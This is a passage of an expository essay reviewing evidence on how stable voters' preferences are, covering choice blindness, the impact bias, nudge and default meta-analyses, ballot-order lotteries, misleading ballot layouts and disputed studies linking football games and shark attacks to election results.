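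Trust in the experimenter also affects correction rates. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, ran three experiments in which participants saw signs of how competent the experimenter was. The less reliable the experimenter seemed, the more often participants reported that they had received the wrong item. A low correction rate therefore partly reflects how much people trust the record in front of them, and no single rate describes how well people know their own minds.

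### Noticing the switch and keeping quiet

Some people may also notice the switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments at the University of Tübingen, with 64 participants in total. Participants chose the more beautiful or attractive picture from pairs shown on a computer, which sometimes presented the rejected picture as the chosen one. They pointed out 56% of the switches with colour photographs and 60% of those with black-and-white faces. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the pairs that had been switched. Participants correctly identified about two-thirds of the switches they had not mentioned at the time (83% for the photographs and 29% for the faces).

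Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after switches they did not report. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never reported a switch, nine said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

People who pick out a switched pair afterwards may not have noticed the switch at the time. Someone who remembers choosing the sunset can work out later that the computer showed the wrong picture. But the pupil measurements don't depend on memory, and they suggest that many people registered that something was wrong. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found a similar gap among 87 adolescents. About 10% objected during the task, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed.

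These experiments used pictures or personal questions, not policies, so the two-thirds figure may not carry over to political surveys. Some people may also have noticed silently in Argentina, where Rieznik and colleagues found that participants were less confident about altered political answers even when they did not report the change. But silent noticing cannot easily explain all of the week-long shift in Sweden, because a participant who knew the record was wrong and kept quiet out of politeness would have had little reason to change their answer on a private form a week later. Some may have noticed the mismatch and decided that the other answer was acceptable.

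### Why accepting a forged answer does not mean having no preference

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, asked 98 people in Ireland to divide imaginary pension contributions among several funds. They then showed participants their choices on a screen, but twice replaced one fund with another. Participants detected 28.5% to 37.2% of the replacements, depending on how one counts participants who noticed the first replacement and so never saw the second.

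McLaughlin and Somerville then classified what people said about the replacements they had missed. In 62% of cases, the reasons fitted the fund they had originally chosen. One person, looking at a biotechnology fund, praised the safety of European government bonds. The reasons fitted the new fund in only 20% of cases, and the remaining 18% of responses were too vague to classify or gave no real reason. Most of these people knew what they wanted but had failed to check that they were getting it. That mistake can be costly, but the remedy is to state more clearly what people are signing. No money was at stake, and participants who spent longer on their choices were more likely to spot a replacement.

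The political experiments also provide evidence that people have real preferences. Strandberg and colleagues found that when the tablet did not alter people's answers, their average rating barely changed over a week. People could not have produced that stability by making up a new answer each time. They were also better at protecting their stronger views, as one would expect if the ratings expressed real attitudes. The Swedish voters who set the false total aside had a preference between the coalitions that did not depend on adding up 12 issues.

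The experiments show that a false belief about what they said earlier can lead people to report an attitude and give reasons for it. Fluent reasons are therefore poor evidence that a view is settled. This weakens the claim that each survey answer reveals a fixed opinion. The experiments give less support to the claim that voters' errors lean the same way, because reported attitudes shift in whichever direction the experimenter moves the answer. Political campaigns also rarely get the chance to alter voters' earlier answers as the experimenters did.

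### Predicting one's own feelings

People who know what they want now may still be wrong about how they will feel when they get it. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have argued since the 1990s that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. They call this the impact bias.

In a 1998 study, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the first years after getting or being denied tenure. On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they succeeded and 3.4 if they failed. Former assistant professors who had faced the decision in the previous five years reported 5.2 and 4.7. The predictions were about 0.7 points too high for success and 1.3 too low for failure. Different people made the predictions and reported the outcomes, so part of the gap could reflect differences between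 the groups.

The same paper covered the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had expected to be less happy a month after a victory for George W. Bush. They were instead about as happy as before, and they thought better of Bush than they had predicted.

Wilson and Gilbert give two main explanations. One is that people who imagine an event tend to overlook what else will be happening in their lives. In a study published in 2000, football fans who first described what else they would be doing in the days after a game predicted that its effect on them would fade sooner. The other is that people fail to foresee how readily they will come to terms with a bad outcome.

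Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that part of the bias comes from how researchers ask the questions. In a typical study, researchers ask people how happy they will be in general if their candidate wins, and later ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. Suppose a voter predicts 8 out of 10, thinking of how the victory itself will feel. Weeks later the voter answers 6 because of a bad day at work, but would still have said 8 about the election. The researchers count the prediction as an error, although it was right about the victory. When Levine and colleagues asked explicitly about feelings towards an election result and an exam grade, people predicted the intensity of those feelings accurately. They also found that most participants misread the general question as being about the event, and that clarifying it reduced the overestimate.

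Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that Levine and colleagues had overlooked many relevant studies, including some that found overestimates without the disputed procedure. Later evidence supports a narrower version of the bias. In 2019 Heather Lench, Levine and colleagues reported on 643 students awaiting exam grades and 706 Americans around the 2016 presidential election. Both groups predicted fairly well how intensely they would feel about the result, but were worse at predicting how often they would have those feelings and how far the result would affect their general mood. The size of the bias therefore depends on which of these a study measures.

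People can exaggerate their future feelings and still choose well. A voter who overestimates both the joy of winning and the misery of losing still knows which result they would prefer. The bias does more harm when people exaggerate some considerations more than others. In a 2003 study by Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, university students expected to be much happier in attractive halls of residence than in unattractive ones, but after they had lived there, students in both kinds of hall were about equally happy. Voters could likewise give too much weight to a vivid difference between two policies, even if that difference would hardly affect their daily lives. These studies do not measure how often that happens, and people may also vote for reasons, such as fairness, that have nothing to do with their own future happiness.

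## Trials that change how options are presented in daily life

Nudge trials record what people do, whereas most of the experiments described so far recorded answers to a questionnaire, where a careless answer usually had no consequences for the respondent. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in 2008 for a change in how options are presented that forbids nothing and barely alters costs. For example, a city might simplify its letters about unpaid bills, or an employer might enrol new staff in a pension unless they object.

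If changing how options are presented altered a large share of real choices, those choices would be poor evidence of what people want, and votes might be too. How much a trial tells us about this depends on the kind of change it tests. Someone who goes to the doctor after a text-message reminder probably meant to go anyway, so the reminder's success does not suggest an unstable preference. The effect of a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, is harder to reconcile with stable preferences, because the same person can end up with opposite outcomes depending on which option is the default.

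### The dispute over the average effect

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect size (d) of 0.43. Two replies in the same journal argued that publication bias had produced most of this average. Correction methods use signs of this bias, such as larger effects in smaller studies, to estimate what the average would be if every study had been published.

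Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined many correction models and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. The average fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.00 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. The conversion from the first section turns these figures into shares of people choosing the promoted option:

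| Average effect | d | From a baseline of 50% | From a baseline of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 0.43 | 68.6% | 19.5% |
| Maier's correction, most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 | 55.0% | 11.9% |
| Maier's correction, all estimates | 0.04 | 51.8% | 10.7% |

Maier and colleagues found that the data fitted a zero average effect and a non-zero one about equally well, so the corrected figure does not prove that nudges fail. For nudges that supply information, the evidence was 34 to 1 in favour of a zero average. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the estimated average was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43.

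In *Meaningless Means #1*, the psychologists Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) objected to both the corrected and uncorrected averages. They looked up the studies with the smallest and largest effects on food choice. In one, people choosing from an imaginary menu picked vegetarian dishes less often when those dishes had their own section (d = −0.24). In the other, a cafeteria made its pasta portions 50% larger, and customers ate more pasta (d = 3.08). The average of the two is 1.42, which would not help anyone predict the effect of a new menu. Barbara Rolls, an author of the pasta study, replied that it had not involved a nudge. Simmons and colleagues also doubted that the true average could be near zero, because some nudges plainly work and others would have to backfire badly enough to cancel them out.

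In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues conceded that their title should have read "no overall evidence". They defended the average as the best guess about a nudge picked at random and as a check on freak results. For instance, the largest effect for a reminder came from a trial of bedtime text messages that made no significant difference across all 46 teenagers. The meta-analysis had used only the result for the 20 who were white and non-Hispanic (d = 1.18). Taking the average for similar nudges into account lowers that estimate to 0.07. Maier and colleagues also calculated that 21.5% of the nudges in the data have a true effect above 0.3.

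A 2026 reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, attributes the near-zero average to an assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. With the average and spread that Maier and colleagues estimate, about 45% of nudges would backfire, yet 91% of the estimates in the data are positive. Under their model, the difference arises because many negative results were never published. Alternatively, few nudges may backfire, while most do almost nothing and a minority do a lot. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but large effects are uncommon under both.

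### Every trial from two government teams

Statistical corrections rest on guesses about missing studies, so a collection with none missing is more informative. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial that two American "nudge units" had run from 2015 to July 2019. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. Typical trials tested whether a simpler letter, a reminder or a comparison with other people led more recipients to pay a bill, get a vaccine or rejoin a savings plan. DellaVigna and Linos compared these with trials published in academic journals:

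| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| Participants | 505,337 | 23.5 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

A rise from 17.2% to 18.6% corresponds to a d of about 0.05. Averaging the odds ratios of the separate trials gives a d of about 0.15, because the nudges had proportionally larger effects in trials where few people acted without a nudge.

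Selective publication explains most of the gap between the two averages. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result were only about a tenth as likely to be published as other trials. Correcting for this lowers the academic average to 3.2 points and closes three-quarters of the gap, though the standard error of 1.9 points makes that fraction uncertain. In the final 2022 version of their paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academic researchers more often approached people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

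In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Simmons and colleagues also object to the 8.7-point average because it combines unlike interventions. The objection is weaker for the government figure of 1.4 points, because most of those nudges had similar effects, between −2 and +8 points. But that figure probably understates how large an effect presentation can have, because the government teams almost never changed a default, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did.

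Familiarity with the published studies may have misled experts about how easily nudges change people's behavior. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the average effect in the government trials, the median guess was 4 percentage points overall and 1.95 among those who designed nudges for a living.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

The same dispute arises in larger reviews. In 2025 Hu and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average effect size was d = 0.27. One correction for publication bias gave 0.29, while a correction for the larger effects found in small studies gave 0.004. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can remove too much of the effect, and they conclude that nudges have modest, uneven effects.

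A reanalysis of climate research shows where the methods part ways. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, re-examined 144 estimates from 91 studies, most of them randomised field trials, of attempts to change behaviour such as energy use and recycling without financial incentives. Before any correction, the average improvement shrank steadily as the studies grew:

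| People per group | Number of estimates | Average improvement (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 82 | 0.335 |
| 100 to 500 | 45 | 0.137 |
| Over 500 | 17 | 0.028 |

The study's main correction treats this decline as a sign of bias and puts the overall average at zero. Without the models that rely on that correction, the estimate was 0.064, and the data did not clearly favour either an average effect or none. Small studies can have larger effects without any bias, because researchers can do more with 50 households than with 5,000. But a government deciding for a whole population needs the figure for large groups, and an effect of 0.028 would raise a share of 50% to about 51.3%. The result also applies more to information, social comparison and other appeals than to nudges in the narrow sense, which supplied only 11 of the estimates. For these nudges, Hardaker and colleagues found a corrected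 improvement of 0.17, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.45.

Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of attempts to change behaviour, including financial incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it, with an interval of 0.044 to 0.08, which excludes zero. An effect of 0.063 would raise a share of 50% to about 53%.

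Telling people what others do has been less effective, at least for health. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covers 89 studies and reports a small average effect that disappeared after correction, and moderate evidence that the true average is zero. These messages appear to influence people less than the published studies had suggested.

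Repeated tests of the same idea can also disagree, and *Scaling Nudges* (2025) lists several examples, including one about voting. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout by more than ten percentage points. In a paper published in 2023, Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale and found no effect.

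### Defaults

Szaszi and colleagues see no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, but they make an exception for defaults. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 default studies by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average effect size (d) of 0.68, equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 50% to 77%.

The best-known case is pension saving. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. 86% of employees hired under the new rule took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. About three-quarters of the new participants kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, which few earlier employees had chosen.

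The gap was even larger for car insurance. New Jersey drivers got a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue after an accident unless they paid for the full right, while Pennsylvania drivers had the full right unless they gave it up for a lower premium. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993 that 75% of Pennsylvania drivers had the full right, against 20% of New Jersey drivers. Drivers weren't randomly assigned to states, so other differences may account for part of the 55-point gap, but the drivers were spending their own money.

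An experiment can isolate the effect of the default on organ donation. In 2003 Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and confirming or changing their donor status. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, and when it was to donate, 82% did. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the test with a much larger sample and found that 62.5% agreed when the default was not to donate, 73.5% when it was to donate, and 69.7% when no option was selected in advance. The default still had an effect, but the difference was 11 percentage points instead of 40, with a confidence interval from roughly 5 to 17.

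The same project found no overall default effect when it repeated another classic study. About 61% of people agreed to hear about future health surveys, whichever answer the form had selected in advance. The wording appeared to have a large effect, as about 92% agreed when the sentence beside the buttons read "Notify me" and only 29% when it read "Do NOT notify me".

Misreading could explain most of that gap. The survey asked everyone whether they would like to be notified, then offered the buttons "Yes" and "No". Under the negative wording, people who wanted notifications had to click "No", yet 71% clicked "Yes", as most people did under the positive wording. In a parallel test about receiving information on organ donation, most people clicked "No" under both wordings. In both tests, people probably answered the question they had just read and overlooked the reversed sentence, in which case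 their preferences were fairly stable and the form recorded them wrongly.

### Signing up and the final result

A default can greatly change how many people are on a register without much changing the outcome the register is meant to improve. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries in 2003. Fewer than 28% of people were registered organ donors where they had to opt in, while more than 85% counted as consenting where they had to opt out. But people in an opt-out country count as consenting even if they have never heard of the scheme. A transplant also depends on the circumstances of the death, the hospital and often the family's agreement.

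Chandrashekar and colleagues cite figures showing that, among richer countries, those with opt-out systems have higher organ donation rates on average, but these countries also differ from the others in many other ways. In 2019 Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in donation after death between opt-out and opt-in systems. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024) followed five countries that had switched to opt-out, including Argentina, Sweden and Wales, and found no increase in donation afterwards.

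The long-run effect on pensions is also modest. James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues estimated in 2024, from nine American company plans, that automatic enrolment eventually raises saving by 0.6% of income. Many employees would have joined later anyway, and many others leave the company and withdraw the money. Enrolment rates alone exaggerate how far the default overrides what people would otherwise have done, because much of the difference disappears over a career as they make other decisions.

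### Why people keep the default

One explanation is inertia. People who intend to join a pension plan put off the paperwork and stay with the default in the meantime. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2009 at a company that had required new employees to state whether they wanted to join. Enrolment soon after hiring was 28 percentage points higher than under the ordinary opt-in procedure, even though the company had set no default. Many people who stay out of an opt-in plan therefore seem to want to join but fail to act on it.

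That failing has little effect on how people vote once they reach the polling station, because no candidate is preselected on the ballot. The nearest equivalent to a preselected option is a candidate's position on the ballot paper, which the next section covers.

Inertia is a weak explanation of the organ donation experiment, because people needed only one extra click to change the default answer. Some may instead have taken the default as advice. In 2006 Craig McKenzie and colleagues found that people who favoured donation were more likely to choose it as the default for others, and that people facing a default inferred that its designer recommended that option. The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues supports this explanation, since defaults had larger effects where people were likely to read them as a recommendation.

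Following such advice is reasonable if the person who set the default is well informed and wants what is good for the chooser. It resembles relying on a party label when voting, and carries the same risk that many people will make the same mistake. How well people choose then depends partly on how well they judge whom to trust, which default experiments do not test.

The third possibility is that many people have only a weak preference, so almost anything can sway them. If so, defaults should fail where people already have plans. In 2013, Erin Bronchetti and colleagues found that a default directing part of a tax refund into savings bonds made no difference to low-income Americans, many of whom had already decided how to spend the money. Research that Conti and colleagues cite likewise finds that a nudge's success depends on whether it promotes something the person already wanted, not on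 whether the person knows about the nudge.

Weak preferences most undermine the idea that a popular decision reveals what people want, although a default that sways someone who barely cares overrides little. A later section covers whether that person has acted against their own interests. In the larger organ donation experiment, at least 11% of people gave whichever answer the form had preselected. If nobody deliberately defied the default, about 63% would have agreed to donate under either form and about 26% would have refused under either.

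## Natural experiments in elections

In some places a lottery decides whose name goes at the top of the ballot. This creates a natural experiment, a real situation in which chance or a rule assigns people or candidates to conditions. Because the votes are real, researchers do not have to guess how much of a laboratory effect would carry over to an election. Other natural experiments, some of them much less reliable, test whether voters punish politicians for events that have nothing to do with politics.

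### California's alphabet lottery

Until 1975, California law put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court then ruled that neither incumbency nor alphabetical order could decide who got the top place, because both gave some candidates an unfair advantage. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, describe the lottery that replaced the old rule. Officials put each letter of the alphabet in a capsule, shake the capsules in a container and draw them one at a time. The order of the draw becomes the alphabet for that election, so if M is drawn before R, Campbell appears above Carlson.

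The draw takes place 82 days before the election, after the deadline for candidates to enter, so nobody can pick a contest to suit the alphabet. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, used these draws to study more than 23,000 local contests between 1996 and 2023, with over 85,000 candidates. Local ballots in California carry no party labels. The regression is

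vote share = β × first + θ(N) + Γ × X + error

The variable "first" is 1 for the candidate at the top of the list and 0 for everyone else, so β is the gain from being listed first. The term θ(N) is a separate baseline for each number of candidates N, and X stands for other traits of the candidate and the contest, such as job title and type of office.

The baseline is needed because first-listed candidates make up a larger share of the candidates in small fields, where everyone gets a larger share of the vote. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) covers 29,076 elections from the same state archive. First-listed candidates got 33% of the vote on average, and the others got 22.9%. Comparing candidates in fields of the same size shrinks that ten-point gap to between 1.3 and 1.5 points. Firoozi and Carney's estimate of β is 1.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval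 of about 1.3 to 1.7.

In a two-candidate race, a gain of 1.5 points moves the margin by 3 points. A candidate who would lose by 49.5% to 50.5% when listed second on the ballot would win by 51% to 49% when listed first. Only about three voters in every 200 need to pick the top name, whoever it belongs to, to produce that change.

Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first on the ballot raised a candidate's chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points. If the effect were the same in two-candidate races, the draw for ballot order would decide about one contest in twenty. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found a similar effect in elections for California city councils and school boards, where first-listed candidates won four to five percentage points more often than expected (as cited in MIT Election Lab, 2026).

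The gain also varies with the candidate's ethnicity. Among non-incumbents, first place raised the chance of winning by nearly nine percentage points for non-white women and by just under 2.5 for white men. Freeder and colleagues inferred gender and ethnicity mostly from names, so some classifications will be wrong. In vote share, non-white candidates gained 1.9 points and white candidates 1.2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between women and men was small enough that it could be due to chance. Non-white candidates may gain more because they tend to have less money and publicity, so the extra attention helps them more.

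### Obscure offices and missing information

The effect of ballot order is largest where voters have little other information. Ho and Imai studied California's statewide elections from 1978 to 2002 and found no detectable effect on Democrats and Republicans in general elections, where the ballot shows each candidate's party. In primaries, where all the candidates for a nomination belong to the same party, being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by about two percentage points. This might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries they examined.

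The largest figure comes from Texas, where each county draws lots for the order of candidates on its primary ballots. Grant (2017), in *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge*, analysed 24 contests for statewide office in 2014. In contests for judgeships and other obscure posts, moving from last place to first on the ballot raised a candidate's share of the vote by nearly ten percentage points.

| Contest | Gain from first place |
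|---|---|
| California general elections, major-party candidates | None detectable |
| California mayors | Near zero |
| California city councils | 1.3 points |
| California school boards | 2 points |
| California primaries, major-party candidates | 2 points |
| California finance officers and school superintendents | 4 points |
| Texas primaries and runoffs, obscure statewide offices | Nearly 10 points |

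The Texas figure compares first place with last place, while the others compare first place with all other places, which usually gives a smaller number. The figures for individual local offices are less certain than the overall average. For mayors, the interval runs from about −1.6 to +1.3 points.

Some people who favour the top name still take account of who the candidates are. Firoozi and Carney found that incumbents gained 2.9 points from being listed first, while other candidates gained 0.9. In elections for school posts, candidates whose job title showed that they worked in education gained 3.0 points, compared with 1.7 for the rest. Candidates described as lawyers or business people gained less than average. Firoozi and Carney infer that many voters read down the list only until they reach someone who looks qualified. This shortcut does little harm if the first qualified candidate is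 about as good as the next one.

Inattention may not explain the whole ballot-order effect. In Colombia, Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz found that campaigns at the top of the ballot raised and spent more money, and that higher spending was correlated with more votes. California's candidates also learn their ballot position nearly twelve weeks before polling day, which gives them and their donors time to react.

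The argument against popular decisions is stronger if the bias keeps helping the same side. Setting the ballot order by lottery prevents that over many elections, but some states list first the party that won the last election for governor. The MIT Election Lab cites a study by Grant, who used nearly five decades of Wyoming elections to estimate that this practice adds two or more percentage points to the favoured candidate's share of the vote. Officials can remove most of the advantage by rotating the names so that each candidate comes first on an equal share of ballots. Long ballots still tire voters when names are rotated, a problem that a later section covers in connection with ballot measures.

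### Ballots that mislead party supporters

A confusing ballot can lead voters with a firm preference to mark the wrong name. In the 2000 presidential election, Palm Beach County, Florida, used a "butterfly" ballot, which listed the candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated in 2001 that this layout led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore to vote for Pat Buchanan by mistake. That was fewer than 1% of the county's Democratic voters, but nearly four times George W. Bush's winning margin in Florida.

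Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* that ballots in North Carolina have misled a much larger share of voters. In several presidential election years, the state printed party labels beside the candidates for president but not beside candidates for some judgeships. Suppose the ballot lists the Democrat first for president. A Democratic voter who knows neither candidate for judge may assume that the first one listed is also the Democrat. That guess is wrong when the judicial candidates appear in the opposite party order, which Arlotto and colleagues call a flip. The order of the judicial candidates depended on their surnames, and in 2016 also on a random draw, so whether a contest was flipped was close to a coin toss.

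The clearest case is the 2016 race for a seat on the state's Supreme Court, which appeared on the ballot without party labels. The ballot listed Donald Trump above Hillary Clinton, but it listed Michael Morgan, whom the Democrats had endorsed, above the Republican-backed Robert Edmunds. Morgan carried 52 (68%) of the 76 counties that Trump won. The same ballot included five state Court of Appeals races with party labels, and in each the Republican carried at least 87% of those counties.

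Arlotto and colleagues estimated how many people voted for the wrong side by comparing six flipped contests with seven others, held between 2004 and 2016. Mistakes by Democrats and Republicans in the same precinct partly cancel out, so the researchers estimated how the effect of a flip changed with the precinct's presidential vote, then extrapolated to a hypothetical precinct where everyone had voted for the same party. Any votes that party's judge loses there because of the flip must be mistakes. They estimated that 12.0% of Democratic partisans (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 19.1%) and 15.4% of Republican partisans (7.5% to 23.3%) voted for the wrong judge.

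These percentages are less certain than the intervals suggest. The data include 37,690 precinct results but only 13 contests, and standard errors calculated from so few groups tend to be too small. A simpler regression puts the share at 16.0% for Democrats and 4.2% for Republicans, and the Republican figure is indistinguishable from zero. Both methods also assume that people who vote for a party's presidential candidate want its judge. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is better, because a flip made no detectable difference in 17 contests where the ballot did print the judges' parties.

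Because supporters of both parties made the mistake, the flips had no detectable effect on the average result in this evenly divided state. Where one party is larger, equal rates of error shrink its lead. If 12% of partisans on each side pick the wrong judge, a 60–40 majority becomes 57.6–42.4, and the larger party still wins. Unequal rates could reverse a close result. At the two error rates the study estimates, a 51% Republican majority would fall to 49.0%, although the study could not establish that the rates really differ.

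These voters knew which party they wanted, but their ballots recorded something else, much as some people in the previous section clicked the wrong button on the health-survey form. Clearer labels are the obvious remedy. The MIT Election Lab describes a 2026 case in which Alaska's ballot for the United States Senate included the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, and a challenger named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. Officials printed "Registered Republican" and "Incumbent" beside the senator's name and no description beside the challenger's.

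### College football

A more damaging claim about voters is that events unrelated to politics change which party they support. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported in 2010 that a win by the local college football team in the ten days before an election added 1.61 percentage points to the incumbent party's vote in the team's home county. Their data covered elections for president, senator and governor over more than four decades. They suggested that a win puts people in a good mood, which people mistake for a sign that the government is doing well. Better teams win more often, so the researchers also used betting odds to isolate surprising results, which should be close to random.

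An effect of that size would be slightly larger than the average gain from being listed first on a California ballot. In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, the political scientists Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes say they found the design convincing. They doubted the effect because the test had little power to detect a realistic one, and a journal would probably have rejected a finding that football made no difference.

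Researchers can't rerun fifty years of football and elections, so in 2015 Fowler and Montagnes tested other predictions that should hold if the effect were real. It should be stronger where people care more about college football, stronger in the team's home county than elsewhere in the state, and stronger when the incumbent is running again. Professional football should have a similar effect. None of these predictions held, and Fowler and Montagnes concluded that the original result was probably a false positive, an apparent effect produced by chance.

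Matthew Graham, Gregory Huber, Malhotra and Mo then added more recent elections and registered their analysis in advance. The estimates shrank, but most were still in the original direction. The researchers concluded in a 2022 paper that the evidence broadly supported the 2010 finding.

Fowler and Montagnes objected that most of the data in the new analysis came from the original study, so a fluke there would carry over. If 1,000 old observations show an effect of 1.6 points and 400 new ones show none, the pooled estimate is still 1.14 points. They simulated what Graham and colleagues should have found if the 2010 finding was a fluke, and if the effect was as large as first reported. The actual results were about what the simulations showed for a fluke, and much weaker than they showed for an effect of that size. In the new elections alone, most of the estimates had the opposite sign.

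Graham and colleagues agreed that the 2010 paper had overstated the effect but maintained that it was real. They argued that Fowler and Montagnes had run too many tests, given too much weight to tests of where the effect should be stronger, and put some years in the wrong group. Because the 2010 analysis with betting odds began in 1985, Graham and colleagues counted the elections of 1980 to 1984 as new data, and they said that the new data, grouped this way, strengthened the original finding.

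In the last rejoinder, Fowler and Montagnes replied that the 2010 study had already used those elections in its analysis without betting odds, so if chance had inflated that estimate, adding the odds would not remove the error. They also pointed out that Graham and colleagues' advance plan had called these years "in-sample".

Andrew Gelman argues in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* that there is too little data to learn much without a strong theory. He doubts the effect is exactly zero, but expects it to be small and to vary from place to place. Fowler agrees that "false positive" is shorthand for an effect too small to matter. The elections since 2006 are therefore evidence against an effect of 1.6 points, but cannot rule out one of a few tenths of a point.

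### Shark attacks

In July 1916, sharks killed four people on the New Jersey coast and in a nearby creek. Achen and Bartels compared county results in that November's presidential election with those from 1912. They estimated that the attacks lowered President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about three percentage points. In their view, voters punish leaders for bad times without asking whether the leaders could have prevented them. Voters may do the same when the economy is weak, which a later section covers.

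In a 2018 reassessment, Fowler and Andrew Hall collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results from every presidential election between 1872 and 2012, and found little sign that attacks reduced the vote for the president's party. The New Jersey estimate became smaller and less certain when they changed the control variables. Achen and Bartels's estimate for beach towns in one county also shrank when Fowler and Hall corrected for changes in town boundaries, and the finding did not hold in the other beach counties. When they made similar comparisons in states and years without shark attacks, they found that a result like the one in New Jersey was likely to arise anyway.

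Achen and Bartels answered that most shark attacks are isolated tragedies that nobody should expect to affect an election, but that the 1916 attacks emptied hotels at the height of the season and ruined the summer for towns that depended on tourism. They also defended their control variables as reflecting New Jersey politics at the time, including some local party bosses' hostility to Wilson.

This answer makes the claim harder to refute but less general. If only attacks on the scale of 1916 count, there is one case, and more data on ordinary attacks cannot test the claim. The economic damage also changes what the case would show, because hotel owners who voted against Wilson after a ruined summer may have thought the federal government should have helped them. That is a political judgement even if Wilson could not have stopped the sharks.

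### How a few events produce a false positive

The shark study compared four beach counties with the rest of New Jersey, but those counties went through the same summer and had industries and newspapers in common, so their votes could move together for reasons other than sharks. If each beach county typically drifts three points from the rest of the state between elections (a standard deviation of three), and all four drift together, a fall of at least three points will happen in about one election in six without any sharks. Someone who treats the four counties as independent will put the chance at one in 44 and mistake an ordinary local swing for strong evidence that sharks affected the vote.

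Assigning ballot order by lottery can still give misleading results if there is only one draw. In 2003 Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported that George W. Bush's share of the vote in California in 2000 was more than nine points higher where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. For statewide contests, California makes one draw and then moves the top name to the bottom in each successive district, so that draw determined which districts listed Bush first. Ho and Imai showed that those districts happened to be more Republican. The share of voters registered as Republicans, which ballot order could not have affected, followed almost the same pattern as Bush's vote. When they compared first place with all the other places, the gap fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

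Krosnick and colleagues had also tested each of the seven candidates separately. If each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, seven independent tests have a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of at least one. The same problem arises when researchers can choose among many sports, disasters and time periods, and readers see only the combination that showed an effect.

This kind of accident is much less likely to affect the results from the local contests that Firoozi and Carney studied. Each election date has its own draw of the alphabet, and the same draw puts a Garcia first in one town and a Nguyen first in another. Over thousands of contests, the local advantages of first-listed candidates even out. That is why the 1.51-point gain has a standard error of only 0.12, while a football effect of about the same size has been in dispute since 2015.

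### When voters react to bad luck

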